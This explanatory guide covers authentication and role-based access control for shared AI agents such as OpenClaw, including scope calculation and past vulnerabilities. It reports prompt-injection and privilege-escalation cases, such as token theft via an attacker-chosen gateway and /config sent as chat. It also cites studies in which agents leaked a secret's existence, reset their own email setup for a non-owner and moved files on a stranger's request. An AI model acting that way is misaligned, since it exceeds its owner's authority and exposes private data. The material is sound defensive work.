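Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Suwansathit and colleagues describe how an attacker could steal one from OpenClaw in early 2026. A tool call could specify which gateway address to contact, and the software didn't check where that address led. If an attacker got the agent to name a server he controlled, OpenClaw's client sent its token there when it connected. He could then connect to the real gateway as an authorized operator. The developers fixed this by limiting tool calls to the local gateway and any remote one the operator had configured.

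A key-bound token is harder to reuse. The Internet Engineering Task Force published one method of binding tokens to keys, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), as RFC 9449 in 2023. Ben's program creates a key pair and keeps the private key. When it requests an access token, it signs a short proof with the private key, and the issuer writes a fingerprint of the matching public key into the token. For every later request, the program signs a new proof containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.

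The receiving service checks the token as usual. It then verifies the proof's signature and checks that the key matches the fingerprint in the token and that the proof is recent and belongs to this request. It can also record each proof's unique number and refuse a proof it has already seen. A thief who has copied only the token can't sign a new proof. This protection fails if the service also accepts the token as an ordinary bearer token, without a proof.

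DPoP doesn't help if the attacker can run programs on Ben's computer and use the private key there. It also doesn't sign the request body, so the service still needs an encrypted connection to protect the message. An agent with unrestricted shell access may be able to read a key stored in its own files, and prompt injection could then expose both the key and the token. Keeping the key in a separate process or a hardware chip that signs proofs without revealing it would prevent this copying, but a hijacked agent could still request signatures.

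According to OpenClaw's *Identity and roles*, devices that connect to control the gateway present a signed identity and go through an approval step called pairing. A device that later reconnects with broader scopes needs a new approval. The signed identity identifies the device, but the gateway still has to identify who is using it.

### Passing a verified identity to the gateway

Often one program checks a login and another needs the result. In OpenClaw, a proxy in front of the gateway can handle the login. The proxy authenticates Ben and adds a header to his request with his identity, such as his email address. The gateway checks that the request came from the network address of a proxy that Ana has listed, reads the header and treats the request as Ben's.

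This depends heavily on how the network is set up. Chidi can impersonate Ben by putting Ben's email address in the header if he can reach the gateway from a listed address without going through the proxy, or if the proxy passes on a header he supplied instead of overwriting it. OpenClaw tells owners to block every other path to the gateway, and by default it rejects proxy logins from the gateway's own machine, where any local program could imitate the proxy. Its security audit always reports this mode as a critical finding to remind the owner that another program handles authentication. Owners also have to list the permitted users, because an empty list admits everyone the proxy can authenticate.

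Some proxies provide stronger evidence of identity than the gateway uses. In a tutorial from iximiuz Labs, the Pomerium proxy sends OpenClaw a signed JWT and a plain header with the user's email address. OpenClaw trusts the request because it comes from Pomerium's network address, and takes the user's identity from the plain header. Its settings can require the JWT to be present, but the documented steps don't include checking the signature. If the gateway did check it, it would reject a forged header from another program even when the network rules were wrong.

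### Linking a chat account to a login

Ben usually writes from Discord, where his messages carry an account number but no token from his employer. To identify him as the same person in both places, the gateway needs a record linking that number to subject 7c41.

A good way to create this record is to have Ben show control of both accounts at about the same time. He logs in on the gateway's web page, and the gateway checks his ID token. The page then shows him a random, single-use code that expires after a few minutes. Ben sends the code to the agent in a private Discord message. Ordinary software in the gateway, not the language model, matches the code to his login and takes the Discord number from the data Discord delivered with the message. The page shows Ben which Discord account sent the code, and the gateway stores the link once he confirms it. Without this confirmation, Chidi could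 talk Ben into revealing the code, send it from his own account and receive Ben's permissions.

OpenClaw gives unknown senders pairing codes. According to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, a code expires after an hour, and each channel can have at most three requests waiting. Pairing records that Ana approved an account, but it doesn't check whose account it is. If a request arrives under Ben's name, she should ask Ben in person or by phone which code he received before she approves it.

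OpenClaw also has a setting, identityLinks, that combines one person's direct messages from several chat services into one conversation. The owner writes these links into the configuration, so they are only as reliable as her information. If she links the wrong account, a stranger could join a conversation that contains Ben's earlier messages. GoClaw's *Roles & Access Control* describes a similar arrangement in a smaller project, where each user's record can list a Telegram user ID, a WhatsApp phone number or a name for the web interface. Phone numbers need particular care because phone companies reassign them after customers give them up.

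Linking Ben's Discord account to his employer's login doesn't make the account as secure as that login. Someone who gets into the account can still write to the agent as Ben, even if his employer requires a security key. Ana's gateway could accept the linked account for free/busy times and require a fresh login for anything riskier. The gateway also needs to be notified when Ben leaves the company, because Discord will keep delivering messages from the linked account even if his employer disables his login that day.

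### When the account itself may be stolen

A valid token shows that the issuer authenticated an account and that the token has not expired. The person using Ben's account may have stolen his laptop or tricked him into giving up his password. If Ben's scheduling agent logs in with his credentials, the gateway can't distinguish the agent from Ben, so the agent needs its own account or token, possibly one that also names Ben as the person it acts for.

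The identity check also doesn't establish whether a request is sensible. Ana can prove who she is and then ask her agent to delete the wrong folder. Ben can paste a stranger's message into his own request without noticing the instructions hidden in it. A better login would prevent neither mistake, so both need other safeguards.

In the fifteenth case study of Shapira and colleagues, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, from his personal address, posing as their owner, Andy. He wrote that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts, and asked the agents to ignore the "fake Andy" until he recovered the accounts. Both agents recognised the message as a likely attempt at manipulation and refused.

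The agents then asked Andy's Discord account for confirmation. Andy replied, "I am still me, your creator," and both agents treated this as proof. But a thief in control of the account would have given much the same answer, so the agents couldn't tell from the reply who was using it. They also congratulated each other on catching the attack, but their agreement added little because both relied on the same Discord account.

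The agents were still right to refuse. An email from an unfamiliar address is a poor reason to abandon an owner's established account, and in this case the claim was false. But their grounds for certainty were weak, since the same reasoning would have protected someone who really had stolen the account. When the researcher offered a photograph and answers to personal questions, Doug objected: "You're offering authentication methods you control." Shapira and colleagues consider that objection sound, but point out that it also leaves an owner who really is locked out with no way to regain the agents' trust.

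### Recovering an account

An owner who is locked out needs a way to prove her identity that she set up before the loss and that doesn't depend on the lost account. Ana could register a second security key, print one-time recovery codes and keep them offline, or name a second administrator who knows her and can meet her or call a number already on file. On a self-hosted agent, she can also log in to the machine and replace the account number on the owner list. Because the machine's login can be used to establish who the owner is, it should have at least as much protection as her chat account.

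An attacker can bypass a strong login if account recovery is weak. If Ana's login requires a hardware key but a help desk will reset it for anyone who knows her birthday, an attacker can avoid needing the key by calling the help desk. The language model should not judge recovery requests, because they consist largely of a story and an appeal for help. The gateway can check recovery codes with ordinary software, and a human administrator can handle all other requests.

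It is harder to decide what the agent should do while a claim is unresolved. Pausing shell commands and configuration changes would limit the damage if the account had been stolen. But if an unsupported email could trigger the pause, Chidi could disable Ana's agent whenever he liked. A reasonable compromise is to alert Ana through every contact route she had already registered, and pause risky actions only if the claimant presents a recovery code or the second administrator confirms the report. The claimant gets no new permissions at this stage.

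Ben's recovery is easier because his identity doesn't depend on Discord alone. If he loses his Discord account, he can log in through his employer, remove the old link and connect a new account without Ana having to judge his story. If he loses his employer login, his employer verifies him and restores it, normally with the same subject, so Ana's records still match. In either case, the gateway should end his old sessions, since a thief may still hold unexpired tokens.

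Ana has more to do if someone has used her agent while posing as her. The person impersonating Chris rewrote Ash's files and tried to pass control to someone else, and a new password doesn't undo changes like these. Before she turns the risky tools back on, Ana should restore the agent's instructions and memory from a clean copy, inspect its scheduled jobs, replace the credentials it could read, and check everyone on its list of permitted users.

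## Defining roles between owner and stranger

Once Ana's gateway has established that a message comes from Ben, it needs a rule for what Ben may do. Under role-based access control (RBAC), Ana assigns Ben a role, and that role determines what he may do. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's project page *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised RBAC in 1992. It became an American national standard in 2004, and by 2010 most users in companies of 500 or more worked under it.

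### The role model

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, built their model from four sets: users, roles, permissions and sessions. A user is normally a person, but they noted that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots", so another AI agent fits without any change. Two relations connect users and permissions to roles:

- User assignment (UA) is a list of pairs of a user and a role, such as (Ben, trusted).
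- Permission assignment (PA) is a list of pairs of a permission and a role, such as (create events, trusted).

Each role can have several users and several permissions, and each user or permission can belong to several roles. If Ana gave thirty colleagues the same four permissions one by one, she would have 120 entries to maintain, and withdrawing one permission from everyone would take thirty edits. With a role, she has 34 entries, thirty in UA that assign colleagues to the role and four in PA that assign permissions to it, and she can withdraw a permission from everyone with one edit.

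Permissions in this model can only allow actions, not deny them. A user with two roles can do everything that either role permits, so Ana can't restrict Ben by adding a "restricted" role to the one he has. She has to remove or replace his current role.

A role also differs from a group, which in most systems is only a list of people. An administrator can look up the members of a Unix group in a file, but finding out what the group may access generally means searching the whole file system. Sandhu and colleagues expected a role to make it about equally easy to find out who belongs to it and what it may access. An allowlist of chat accounts shows only who belongs to it, so by that test it is a group.

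A session is one user's period of work, during which some or all of her roles are active. Someone with a powerful role can leave it inactive most of the time. Ana, for example, could make routine requests over Discord under the trusted role and activate the owner role only for maintenance, after a fresh login. Then neither a thief using her Discord account nor a malicious document in the shared folder could reach the shell during a routine request.

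Each session belongs to one user from start to finish. A group chat doesn't fit that definition, because Ben and Chidi may write one after the other in the same conversation, so the gateway has to treat each caller's request as a separate session, even when the prompt contains one continuous discussion.

Roles can inherit permissions from other roles. In an example from Sandhu and colleagues, a physician has every permission of a health-care provider and more, so physician is the more senior role. The relation "at least as senior as", written ≥, is a partial order. Every role is at least as senior as itself. If a specialist ranks above a physician and a physician above a provider, the specialist ranks above the provider. Two different roles can't each rank above the other. The order is called partial because some pairs of roles may have no ranking between them. For example, specialists and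 primary-care physicians both inherit from physician, but neither inherits from the other.

Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, use the term "authorized permissions" for everything a role permits, directly or by inheritance. For a role r:

authorized permissions(r) = { p : (p, s) is in PA for some role s with r ≥ s }

In words, take r and every role junior to it, and collect the permissions listed for any of them.

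The model can also forbid combinations of roles, so that nobody can commit a fraud alone. Ferraiolo and colleagues define each rule by a set of roles and a number n, which is at least two. Under static separation of duty, no user may have n or more of the roles in the set. A company might forbid anyone to have three or more of its four purchasing roles. Dynamic separation of duty lets one person have the roles but not use them together. A cashier who is also a supervisor must give up the cashier role, which closes her own drawer, before she can approve corrections to a drawer.

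These rules work only if each person has one identity in the system, as Sandhu and colleagues point out. Agents that act for people make this condition harder to meet. If Ana required two callers to agree before anyone changed the shared folder, Ben could propose a change and his scheduling agent could approve it. The gateway would count them as two users, even though the agent acts for Ben.

### Four roles for Ana's agent

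Ana's callers need four different sets of permissions, and four roles can supply them.

| Role | Caller | Permissions listed for the role | Inherited permissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Ana | Read mail, run shell commands, schedule jobs, change configuration | All four of the trusted role's | 8 |
| Trusted | Ben | See free/busy times, create events, read a shared folder | Chat, from non-owner | 4 |
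| Non-owner | Chidi | Chat | None | 1 |
| Peer agent | Ben's agent | See free/busy times, create events | None | 2 |

The roles give Ben, Chidi and Ben's agent exactly the seven permissions they need between them, with no errors. The owner flag produced at least four errors however Ana set it.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because each role was designed to fit a single caller. Suppose Dora, a colleague from another team, needs to chat and arrange meetings but should not have access to the shared folder. The trusted caller role would give her that access, while the non-owner role would not let her chat or arrange meetings. Ana has to accept one of these errors or add a fifth role. Roles work well only to the extent that callers fall into groups with the same needs.

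The owner role combines two kinds of authority that the formal model separates. Reading mail is an ordinary permission, but changing the configuration includes deciding who has which role. Sandhu and colleagues reserve permissions of the second kind for separate administrative roles, and describe mainframe systems in which a security officer could change permissions but had no access to the resources. A company with one agent for a whole department could do the same, so that the technician who assigns roles can't read anyone's mail through the agent. The company would also have to block shell commands from accessing the gateway's files, since anyone who can edit those files can assign roles.

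### Why peer agent is not a rung on the ladder

The four roles can't be ranked from top to bottom, because neither the non-owner nor the peer agent (other people's software) has all of the other's permissions. Of the two, only the non-owner can chat, and only the peer agent can see free/busy times and create events.

This matters for software that stores roles as numbers and allows an action whenever the caller's number is high enough, because no choice of numbers gives the right result. If peer agents rank below strangers, every stranger can create events in Ana's calendar. If they rank above strangers, Ben's agent can chat. If the two roles have the same number, both happen.

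Withholding chat from a program reduces the risk of prompt injection, which can arrive in free text from another agent. A scheduling agent doesn't need chat, because it can do its whole job with fixed requests that contain little more than dates and times.

A trusted caller has both of a peer agent's permissions, but it is safer for Ana to list them under each role than to save two entries by letting the trusted role inherit from the peer agent role. In Ferraiolo and colleagues' standard, anyone assigned to a senior role also counts as a user of its junior roles, so inheritance would make Ben a peer agent. Ana might later add a rule that no caller may be both trusted and a peer agent, to stop Ben's software from acquiring Ben's role by mistake. Because the standard applies such rules to inherited membership as well, every trusted caller would break the rule, and Ana could have none. Listing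 the permissions separately also ensures that a permission she later gives to peer agents doesn't pass to trusted callers unnoticed.

### The default role

Non-owner is the default role, held by anyone Ana hasn't given another. On most chat services, anybody can open another account, so if she removes someone's role or blocks them, they can return as a stranger with the default permissions. The non-owner role should therefore include only permissions she would give to the public.

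As a stranger, Ana can talk with the agent but cannot have it use tools. Shapira and colleagues note that strangers' requests use up the owner's computing budget even when they do no other harm, so the role could usefully cap the number and length of a stranger's messages.

The gateway should apply the default role only to a person who has no other role. If it added other roles on top of the default, Ben's agent would gain the chat permission.

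The gateway should refuse a message from a sender it can't identify at all. The sender may be a person or a program, so either the non-owner or the peer agent role could apply. These roles have no permissions in common, so no permission is safe to grant in both cases. Following the principle of fail-safe defaults, the gateway should also refuse messages if it can't load the list of role assignments.

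### Who else can read the reply

A role limits what a caller may request but not who reads the answer. In the first case study of Shapira and colleagues, a researcher named Natalie asked Ash, an agent she didn't own, to keep secret a made-up password in an email. Ash agreed and said it would "reply silently via email only," but it also posted about the exchange in a public Discord channel, which revealed the secret's existence but not its content.

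Natalie then asked Ash to delete the email. Ash had no tool for this and suggested other remedies, but she kept pressing. After she confirmed twice, Ash reset its entire local email set-up. This cut Ash off from its mail but left the message on the provider's server, where its owner, Chris, could still see it. The next day, Chris asked Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash published a long account of the episode on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, which again made the secret's existence public.

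A properly enforced non-owner role would have prevented the reset, because Natalie would have had no shell access. It would not have prevented either post, because Ash had permission to write in the Discord channel and Chris was entitled to ask for a summary. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents did not reliably track who could see which channels.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, point out that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. For a shared channel, this leads to a simple rule: a reply may contain only what every reader may see. If A is the set of people and agents who can read the channel:

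permitted content(A) = the intersection of readable(x) for all x in A

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chidi share a channel with Ana's agent, and Ben asks when she is free on Thursday. Ben is allowed to see her free/busy times, but Chidi is not and would read any reply posted in the channel, so the agent should reply to Ben privately. It should also reply privately if Ana asks in the channel for a summary of her latest mail, because her permission to see the mail doesn't extend to Ben and Chidi.

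A refusal can reveal information about other people's access. *Harness-MU*, a 2026 design for agents with several users, has a language model plan a separate response for each person, after other software has supplied each person's authorization as a fixed fact. The planner's instructions forbid telling a refused user who else has access or that a list of authorized people exists. The agent should instead decline politely and offer help with something that isn't sensitive.

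Language models apply the audience rule poorly when the software leaves it to them. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on artificial workplace conversations. In each, the model spoke for one member of a team of twenty and had notes that mixed that person's preferences with something private, such as a health condition. A colleague then asked a legitimate question, which a careless answer could address by revealing the private information. In one version only that colleague would read the reply, and in the other the whole group would. In both, the model received a note on who should not learn the private information.

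GPT-5.5 disclosed private information in 14 percent of cases with one reader and 27 percent with a group. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 10 and 23 percent. Four of the five smaller models also did worse in groups, while Llama 3.1 8B leaked in about 60 percent of cases either way. Ruzzetti and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a model has to track. N readers and K private facts make N × K pairs, and one unsuitable pair is enough for a leak. A language model wrote the conversations and another judged the replies, so the exact rates may not carry over to real offices. The comparison between one reader and many is more reliable because both versions used the same material.

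The gateway can work out who the readers are before it builds the prompt, then leave out anything that even one of them isn't allowed to see and withhold the tools that would fetch it. This limits Ana, because if a single stranger is in a channel, the agent can discuss only what the default role allows there. On many chat services, people who join later can also read earlier replies, so in a channel that anyone can join, the gateway should assume that a stranger is always reading.

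### Microsoft's three roles

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in cloud systems and can repair them. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. According to Microsoft, the agent comes with three roles.

| Role | What its holder can do | What its holder can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | View conversations, logs and incidents | Chat, request actions or change anything |
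| Standard User | Chat, run diagnostics, request actions | Approve actions or change the agent's connections to other systems |
| Administrator | Approve actions and change the agent's configuration | No restrictions listed |

These roles do form a hierarchy, and someone without a role has no access, which is reasonable for a tool that only a company's own staff should use. The Reader role is nearly the reverse of Ana's non-owner role. A Reader can see the agent's conversations but can't write to it, whereas Chidi can write to Ana's agent but can't see anyone else's exchanges. An auditor needs the Reader's permissions, and a stranger needs Chidi's. Because Readers can open conversations, everyone with a role can apparently see what the agent tells an Administrator.

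The Azure agent also separates asking from approving, which Ana's four roles don't do. An engineer with the Standard User role can ask the agent to fix a configuration problem. The agent drafts a plan but can't carry it out until an Administrator approves it. This falls short of strict separation of duty, because Administrators can chat too, and Microsoft describes nothing that would stop one from approving a plan she requested herself. A rule that nobody may approve her own request would prevent this.

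Standard Users can upload documents to the agent's knowledge base. If the agent draws on these documents when it drafts a plan, a Standard User can influence actions she has no right to approve, so the Administrator needs to review the plan carefully.

Microsoft enforces the roles on its servers. The web page may show a button that a user isn't allowed to use, but the server rejects the request. Alongside the roles, run modes determine whether the agent asks before acting, and the agent's own Azure permissions limit which systems it can access. Even an approved plan fails if the agent's account can't access the system involved.

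### Attributes, relationships and single resources

Attribute-based access control uses rules about the caller, the object and the circumstances in place of a list of roles. Ana could let anyone from her company create events that last less than an hour and fall on a weekday, conditions that ordinary roles don't express. NIST says this approach "can be easy to set up but complex to manage". For example, Ana can no longer find out what Ben can do by looking up his role and its permissions, because the answer depends on the event, the day and perhaps on claims that Ben's employer can change without telling her.

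Relationship-based rules derive permissions from links between people and things. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes Google's Zanzibar as storing the permissions for all of Google's services in one graph of such links. Relationship-based rules work well for a policy like "anyone invited to a meeting may read its agenda", for which Ana would otherwise need a separate role for every meeting. But anyone who can create a link can grant access. If Ben's agent may create events and choose the guests, it can also decide who reads the agendas.

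Sharma and Grossman's system, AC4A, attaches permissions to individual resources. Each permission combines an action with a position in a tree of resources, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. Permission for a month covers every day in it. When an agent makes a call, a function supplied by the calendar's developer uses the call's arguments to determine which resources the call needs. AC4A subtracts the resources the agent's permissions cover and allows the call only if nothing is left. If an agent with access only to June requests June and July, AC4A blocks the call because July is left over.

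In a demonstration with a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet, AC4A let an agent read the calendar for June but not July. It also stopped the agent from creating an event on 29 June, because permission to read doesn't include permission to create. The agent later needed separate permissions to book one specific flight and to read the credit card. The same permissions worked for an agent that used a web browser, where AC4A covered the forbidden parts of each page before the agent could view them. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests deliberately, so the demonstration shows that the checks work but not how often they would obstruct ordinary tasks.

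AC4A's permissions are far more specific than Ana's eight, though not in every respect. In the demonstration, checking availability and reading events both required read access, so her distinction between free/busy times and events would need an extra action or another branch of the tree. A permission can't include a condition such as "purchases under $200". It also lasts until someone removes it, so an agent permitted to change one event could later delete a different event on the same date. Sharma and Grossman consider maintenance the biggest practical limitation, because someone has to keep the mapping from calls to resources correct as each application changes.

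Sharing an agent raises another problem, because AC4A grants permissions to the agent regardless of who is asking. If Ana's agent may read events in June, it may also read them for Chidi. The gateway could instead attach AC4A's permissions to Ana's roles, so that, for instance, trusted callers can create events in June and July, and peer agents only in June.

### Too many roles, or roles too broad

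A common complaint about roles is that they multiply. NIST's *Role Engineering and RBAC Standards* describes a European bank with over 50,000 employees, where a project to introduce RBAC identified about 1,300 roles. Ana's eight permissions allow 256 combinations, and permissions for single folders or months allow vastly more. *Permit* (2026) proposes building permissions into a model's text generation. It accepts that real organisations need several levels of access, but notes that the overhead of systems with explicit roles grows with the number of roles and levels.

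One person's agent won't have enough callers to need 1,300 roles, but it could still accumulate one for the budget folder, another for the travel folder, and so on. Ana can avoid this by using roles for kinds of caller and recording each caller's access details separately. Ben and Dora then both have the trusted role, but only Ben's entry lists a folder he may read. But Ana can no longer tell everything a caller may access from the role alone, and a long list of access details can become as hard to review as a long list of roles.

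Roles are also too broad for any single task. When Ben asks for a meeting on Thursday, his role permits reading the shared folder, though the request doesn't require it. Zhou and Zhang add that the permissions a task needs depend on how the agent does it. In their example, an agent can prepare a report by processing approved records locally or by retrieving a larger set of records and sending it to an outside service. The outside service may require every permission the agent requests for it, even though the agent could finish the report without them.

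A role sets an upper limit, which the gateway can narrow for each task. Zhou and Zhang describe a task grant as part of a user's authority that the agent receives under stated conditions, within the organisation's policy. For Ben's meeting request, the gateway could offer the model only the calendar tools. If the gateway misclassified the task and left the folder available, Ben would still get nothing beyond his role. Without roles, a caller who described his task persuasively enough might get the agent to do anything it can.

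Ordinary roles don't track totals, so they can't enforce limits on them. Ben may create events, and his role doesn't stop him from creating five hundred. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorizes one purchase, which her agent then delegates to two other agents. Each may buy one item, so together they can buy two without either exceeding its own limit. Sandhu and colleagues left control over sequences of operations out of their 1996 model and expected designers to add it on top.

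Treating a verified identity as evidence of good intentions or authority is a more serious mistake. In Shapira and colleagues' sixteenth case study, Natalie separately asked the agents Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied, later explaining that it had given more weight to the research context of her request. After the two agents compared notes, Mira concluded that being a legitimate research correspondent did not make Natalie a legitimate system administrator, and said it would stop complying with such requests. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this new policy in Mira's memory files. Natalie's identity was never in question, but Mira needed a record of what its owner had authorized her to do.

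A role assignment provides that record, but it reflects Ana's opinion of Ben on the day she made it, and a signature check can't confirm that she was right. The name "trusted" makes this easy to forget, but the role only grants four permissions. If Ana has misjudged Ben, he can fill her calendar with false meetings and copy the shared folder, but his role gives him no access to her mail.

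## From a verified identity to the permissions for one request

Ben's role describes what he may do in general, but Ana's gateway needs more than the role to decide whether to allow a particular action. The device Ben is using may have fewer permissions than he does, his login may carry its own permissions, and two messages that arrive by the same route may contain very different requests.

### The calculation

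The pseudocode below makes the decision in order. The sign ∪ joins two sets, and ∩ keeps only what both contain.

```
decide(request):
    person = verified_identity(request)
    if person is missing: refuse

    role = look_up_role(person)
    if role is missing or undefined: refuse

    granted = expand(device_scopes(request) ∪ identity_scopes(person))
    if the connection has a session cap:
        granted = granted ∩ expand(session_cap)
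    allowed = granted ∩ expand(role.ceiling)

    needed = scopes_needed(request.action, request.parameters)
    if needed is missing: refuse
    if allowed does not contain all of needed: refuse

    if not target_permitted(person, role, request): refuse
    if the log entry cannot be written: refuse
    allow
```

The first step covers the token and account checks described earlier. The function "expand" adds every scope that a broader one includes, so a caller with write also has read. "Target_permitted" checks whether the caller may act on the request's specific target, since Ben may be allowed to send messages but not in Ana's conversation.

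Some harmless actions, such as checking that the gateway is running, may need no scope. Their entry should be an empty set of scopes, which passes the check, while an action with no entry is refused. OpenClaw's voice-channel flaw arose because the code treated a missing value as a yes.

The gateway should log refusals as well as approvals, and record the role and scopes in force at the time of each request. Otherwise, if Ana changed Ben's role the next day, she could not work out why the gateway had let him do something. Refusing requests when logging fails is more debatable, because a full disk would then stop the agent. An owner who only uses the agent to book meetings might prefer to lose the record.

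### OpenClaw's named roles

OpenClaw introduced named operator roles in August 2026. Its release notes, *v2026.8.1*, also list scopes granted by verified identity, as well as audit records of the gateway's decisions. An operator is anyone who controls the gateway through its web interface, command line or programming interface. The role belongs to a personal profile tied to a verified login, and it also covers chat accounts that an administrator has linked to that profile. Roles are optional, and a gateway configured without them has no role limits.

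OpenClaw gives an example with two roles for a team that shares an agent called roboclaw. In this scheme, a session is a stored conversation with an agent, whereas Sandhu and colleagues used the word for a user's period of work.

| Setting | Maintainer | Guest |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's sessions | Can take part | Can read |
| Agents | roboclaw | roboclaw |
| Role ceiling | Read, write, approvals | Session read, session write |
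| Sandbox for new sessions | Whatever the agent's settings specify | Required |

The first setting can also be "none", which hides other people's sessions, or "suggest", which lets someone read a session and propose messages for it. Adding a person to a session can raise their "view" or "suggest" access for that session only.

The agent allowlist limits which agents a person can start, including in existing sessions. This matters because OpenClaw's scopes govern operations on the gateway and have no equivalent of Ana's "see free/busy times". To reproduce her table, Ana would set up one agent with only the calendar and folder tools and another with no tools, then list the first for Ben's role and the second for Chidi's. Each caller's role would determine which agent they can use, and that agent's tools would determine what it can do for them.

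If a role requires a sandbox, each person with that role gets their own, with a private workspace. The gateway stores the requirement when it creates the session, and a later change of role can't remove it. If the sandbox software is unavailable, the run fails instead of moving to the host machine. A guest can't start a run in a colleague's session that executes on the host, even if the colleague invites them.

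OpenClaw looks for a person's role in three places and uses the first valid answer:

1. A role that an administrator has assigned to the profile.
2. A configured list that maps GitHub logins to roles, if the profile has a verified GitHub identity.
3. The default role, which the configuration must name whenever it defines any roles.

The list of GitHub logins lets Ana assign roles to colleagues before they first sign in, or use the same assignments on several gateways. But a GitHub login, like a Telegram username, can later belong to someone else, so it seems safer to assign powerful roles directly to a profile.

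A direct assignment takes precedence over the GitHub list, so Ana can use one to demote someone the list makes a maintainer. But if she later clears the assignment, thinking that this removes his remaining access, the list applies again and he becomes a maintainer again. OpenClaw's user list helps here by showing each person's effective role and which of the three sources it came from.

The pseudocode refuses a caller whose assigned role no longer exists. OpenClaw instead gives such a caller the default role, and for hardened installations it recommends a default that denies everything. If an owner made "maintainer" the default for convenience, the caller would become a maintainer even if their old role had fewer permissions.

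### Ben's scopes, step by step

OpenClaw listed eight operator scopes in September 2026 and ten by late October. The two additions, session read and session write, make a narrow guest role possible. OpenClaw's *Team setup* recommends them for guests because ordinary read and write apply to the whole gateway. Ordinary read gives access to the logs and the user directory, and ordinary write allows sending messages through chat channels and controlling connected computers.

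Some scopes include others:

- Admin includes every other scope.
- Write includes read, talk (the scope for voice conversations), session read and session write.
- Read includes session read.
- Session write includes session read.

Suppose Ben has the guest role and connects from a laptop that Ana approved for reading. Her configuration also gives his verified email address read and write permissions. A proxy in front of the gateway can further limit a single connection by sending a session cap, but here it sends none.

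| Step | Scopes |
|---|---|
| Approved for the device | Read |
| Granted to Ben's identity | Read, write |
| Union, with everything it includes | Read, write, talk, session read, session write |
| After the session cap | The same five, because there is no cap |
| After the guest ceiling | Session read, session write |

OpenClaw compares what scopes permit, not just their names. Ben's grants are read and write, and the ceiling lists session read and session write. His write grant includes both session scopes. If OpenClaw compared only the names, it would find no match and Ben would wrongly get nothing.

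With these two scopes, Ben can use the agent for his own work and do little else.

| Ben's request | Scope needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Send a message in his own session | Session write | Allow |
| Read the gateway's logs | Read | Refuse |
| Delete one of his archived sessions | Write | Refuse |
| Change a setting with /config set | Admin | Refuse |

If Ana removed the grant to Ben's email address, only the device's read scope would remain, and the guest ceiling would reduce that to session read. Ben could then follow conversations but not write in them, even though his role permits writing. Giving him a more powerful role wouldn't help, because the missing scope has to come from the device or the identity grant.

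A session cap of read would have the same effect as removing the grant. An empty cap leaves no scopes, while an absent cap imposes no limit. These rules are awkward for whoever maintains the proxy, because a fault that drops the header gives the caller more access and a fault that blanks it removes all access.

### Why the ceiling only removes

Let D be the device's scopes, I the identity grant, C the session cap and R the role ceiling. If there is no cap, C contains every scope. Then:

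allowed = expand(D ∪ I) ∩ expand(C) ∩ expand(R)

The result can't contain anything outside expand(D ∪ I), whatever Ana writes in R. If she put admin in the guest ceiling by mistake, Ben would have the five scopes from his grants but would not be an administrator. If she granted admin to his email address by mistake, the guest ceiling would limit him to the two session scopes. Ben would become an administrator only if she made both mistakes.

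The union offers no such protection, because one wrong entry in either list adds a scope. It exists for convenience, which the ceiling makes reasonably safe. With an identity grant, Ben can use a new laptop without Ana having to approve the machine for everything he does. The grant lasts only for the connection and doesn't change the device's own record.

A limit on permissions should never add any, but OpenClaw once had a fault that gave callers more access than their identity allowed. According to OSV's *Gateway plugin HTTP auth* (2026), a caller whose identity carried only the read scope could send a request to a plugin, an add-on to the gateway, and OpenClaw would run the request with the write scope. The severity was low, 2.0 out of 10. OpenClaw now starts an ordinary plugin request with write if the request names no scopes, then applies the role ceiling, so somebody with a read-only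 role keeps only read.

### Actions nobody has classified

A method is a named operation that a client can call. OpenClaw denies any method that has no scope assigned to it, which is an example of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

OpenClaw's gateway tool let the model change settings on the owner's behalf, and the developers at first maintained a list by hand of the settings it could not change. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* explains that the number of settings grew faster than the list. A prompt injection could therefore lead the model to make lasting changes to how the agent ran commands, used the network or forwarded credentials. The developers replaced the list with one of settings the model may change.

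### The same method, different parameters

The scope a request needs often depends on more than the method's name. In OpenClaw, reading the voice settings requires the read scope, but a caller who asks for the secrets in them needs another scope as well. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol operator methods* describes a method that runs any available tool. The caller must be an administrator to run the tool for scheduled jobs, the gateway or connected devices, and needs the write scope for any other tool.

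The hardest case is chat.send, which delivers a message to an agent. This is a write operation, and since session scopes were introduced, session write is enough in a person's own sessions. But a message can also contain a command that the gateway runs itself, such as "/config set", which changes the configuration and requires admin. If the gateway checks only the method, a caller with write access can make changes reserved for administrators.

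OpenClaw had this fault three times in the spring of 2026. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-26501* (2026) describes the first. Clients with the write scope could not change settings through the configuration methods, but could change them by sending /config as a chat message. The developers fixed this in version 2026.3.7, in early March.

The gap in the command for editing allowlists, mentioned earlier, stayed open until version 2026.3.24. According to OSV, the gateway accepted the message because the caller had write permission, then marked it as coming from someone authorized to use commands. The allowlist command relied on that mark and rewrote the list of people who could contact the agent. The same caller would have received an error for trying to edit the list directly. The developers had already added an administrator check to the configuration and plugin commands, but not to the allowlist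 command.

The third fault affected several commands that already had a check. When a session was set to deliver replies to an outside chat service, the software could treat a client's message as a command from that service, even though the message still carried the client's lower scopes. According to Corgea, this let callers with only the write scope resolve approvals and use some administrative commands. Version 2026.5.18 fixed the fault.

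Only a client already logged in with write access could exploit these flaws, but a role ceiling depends on keeping write access separate from admin access. The three repairs suggest putting the check in the function that saves the configuration, where every route must pass it.

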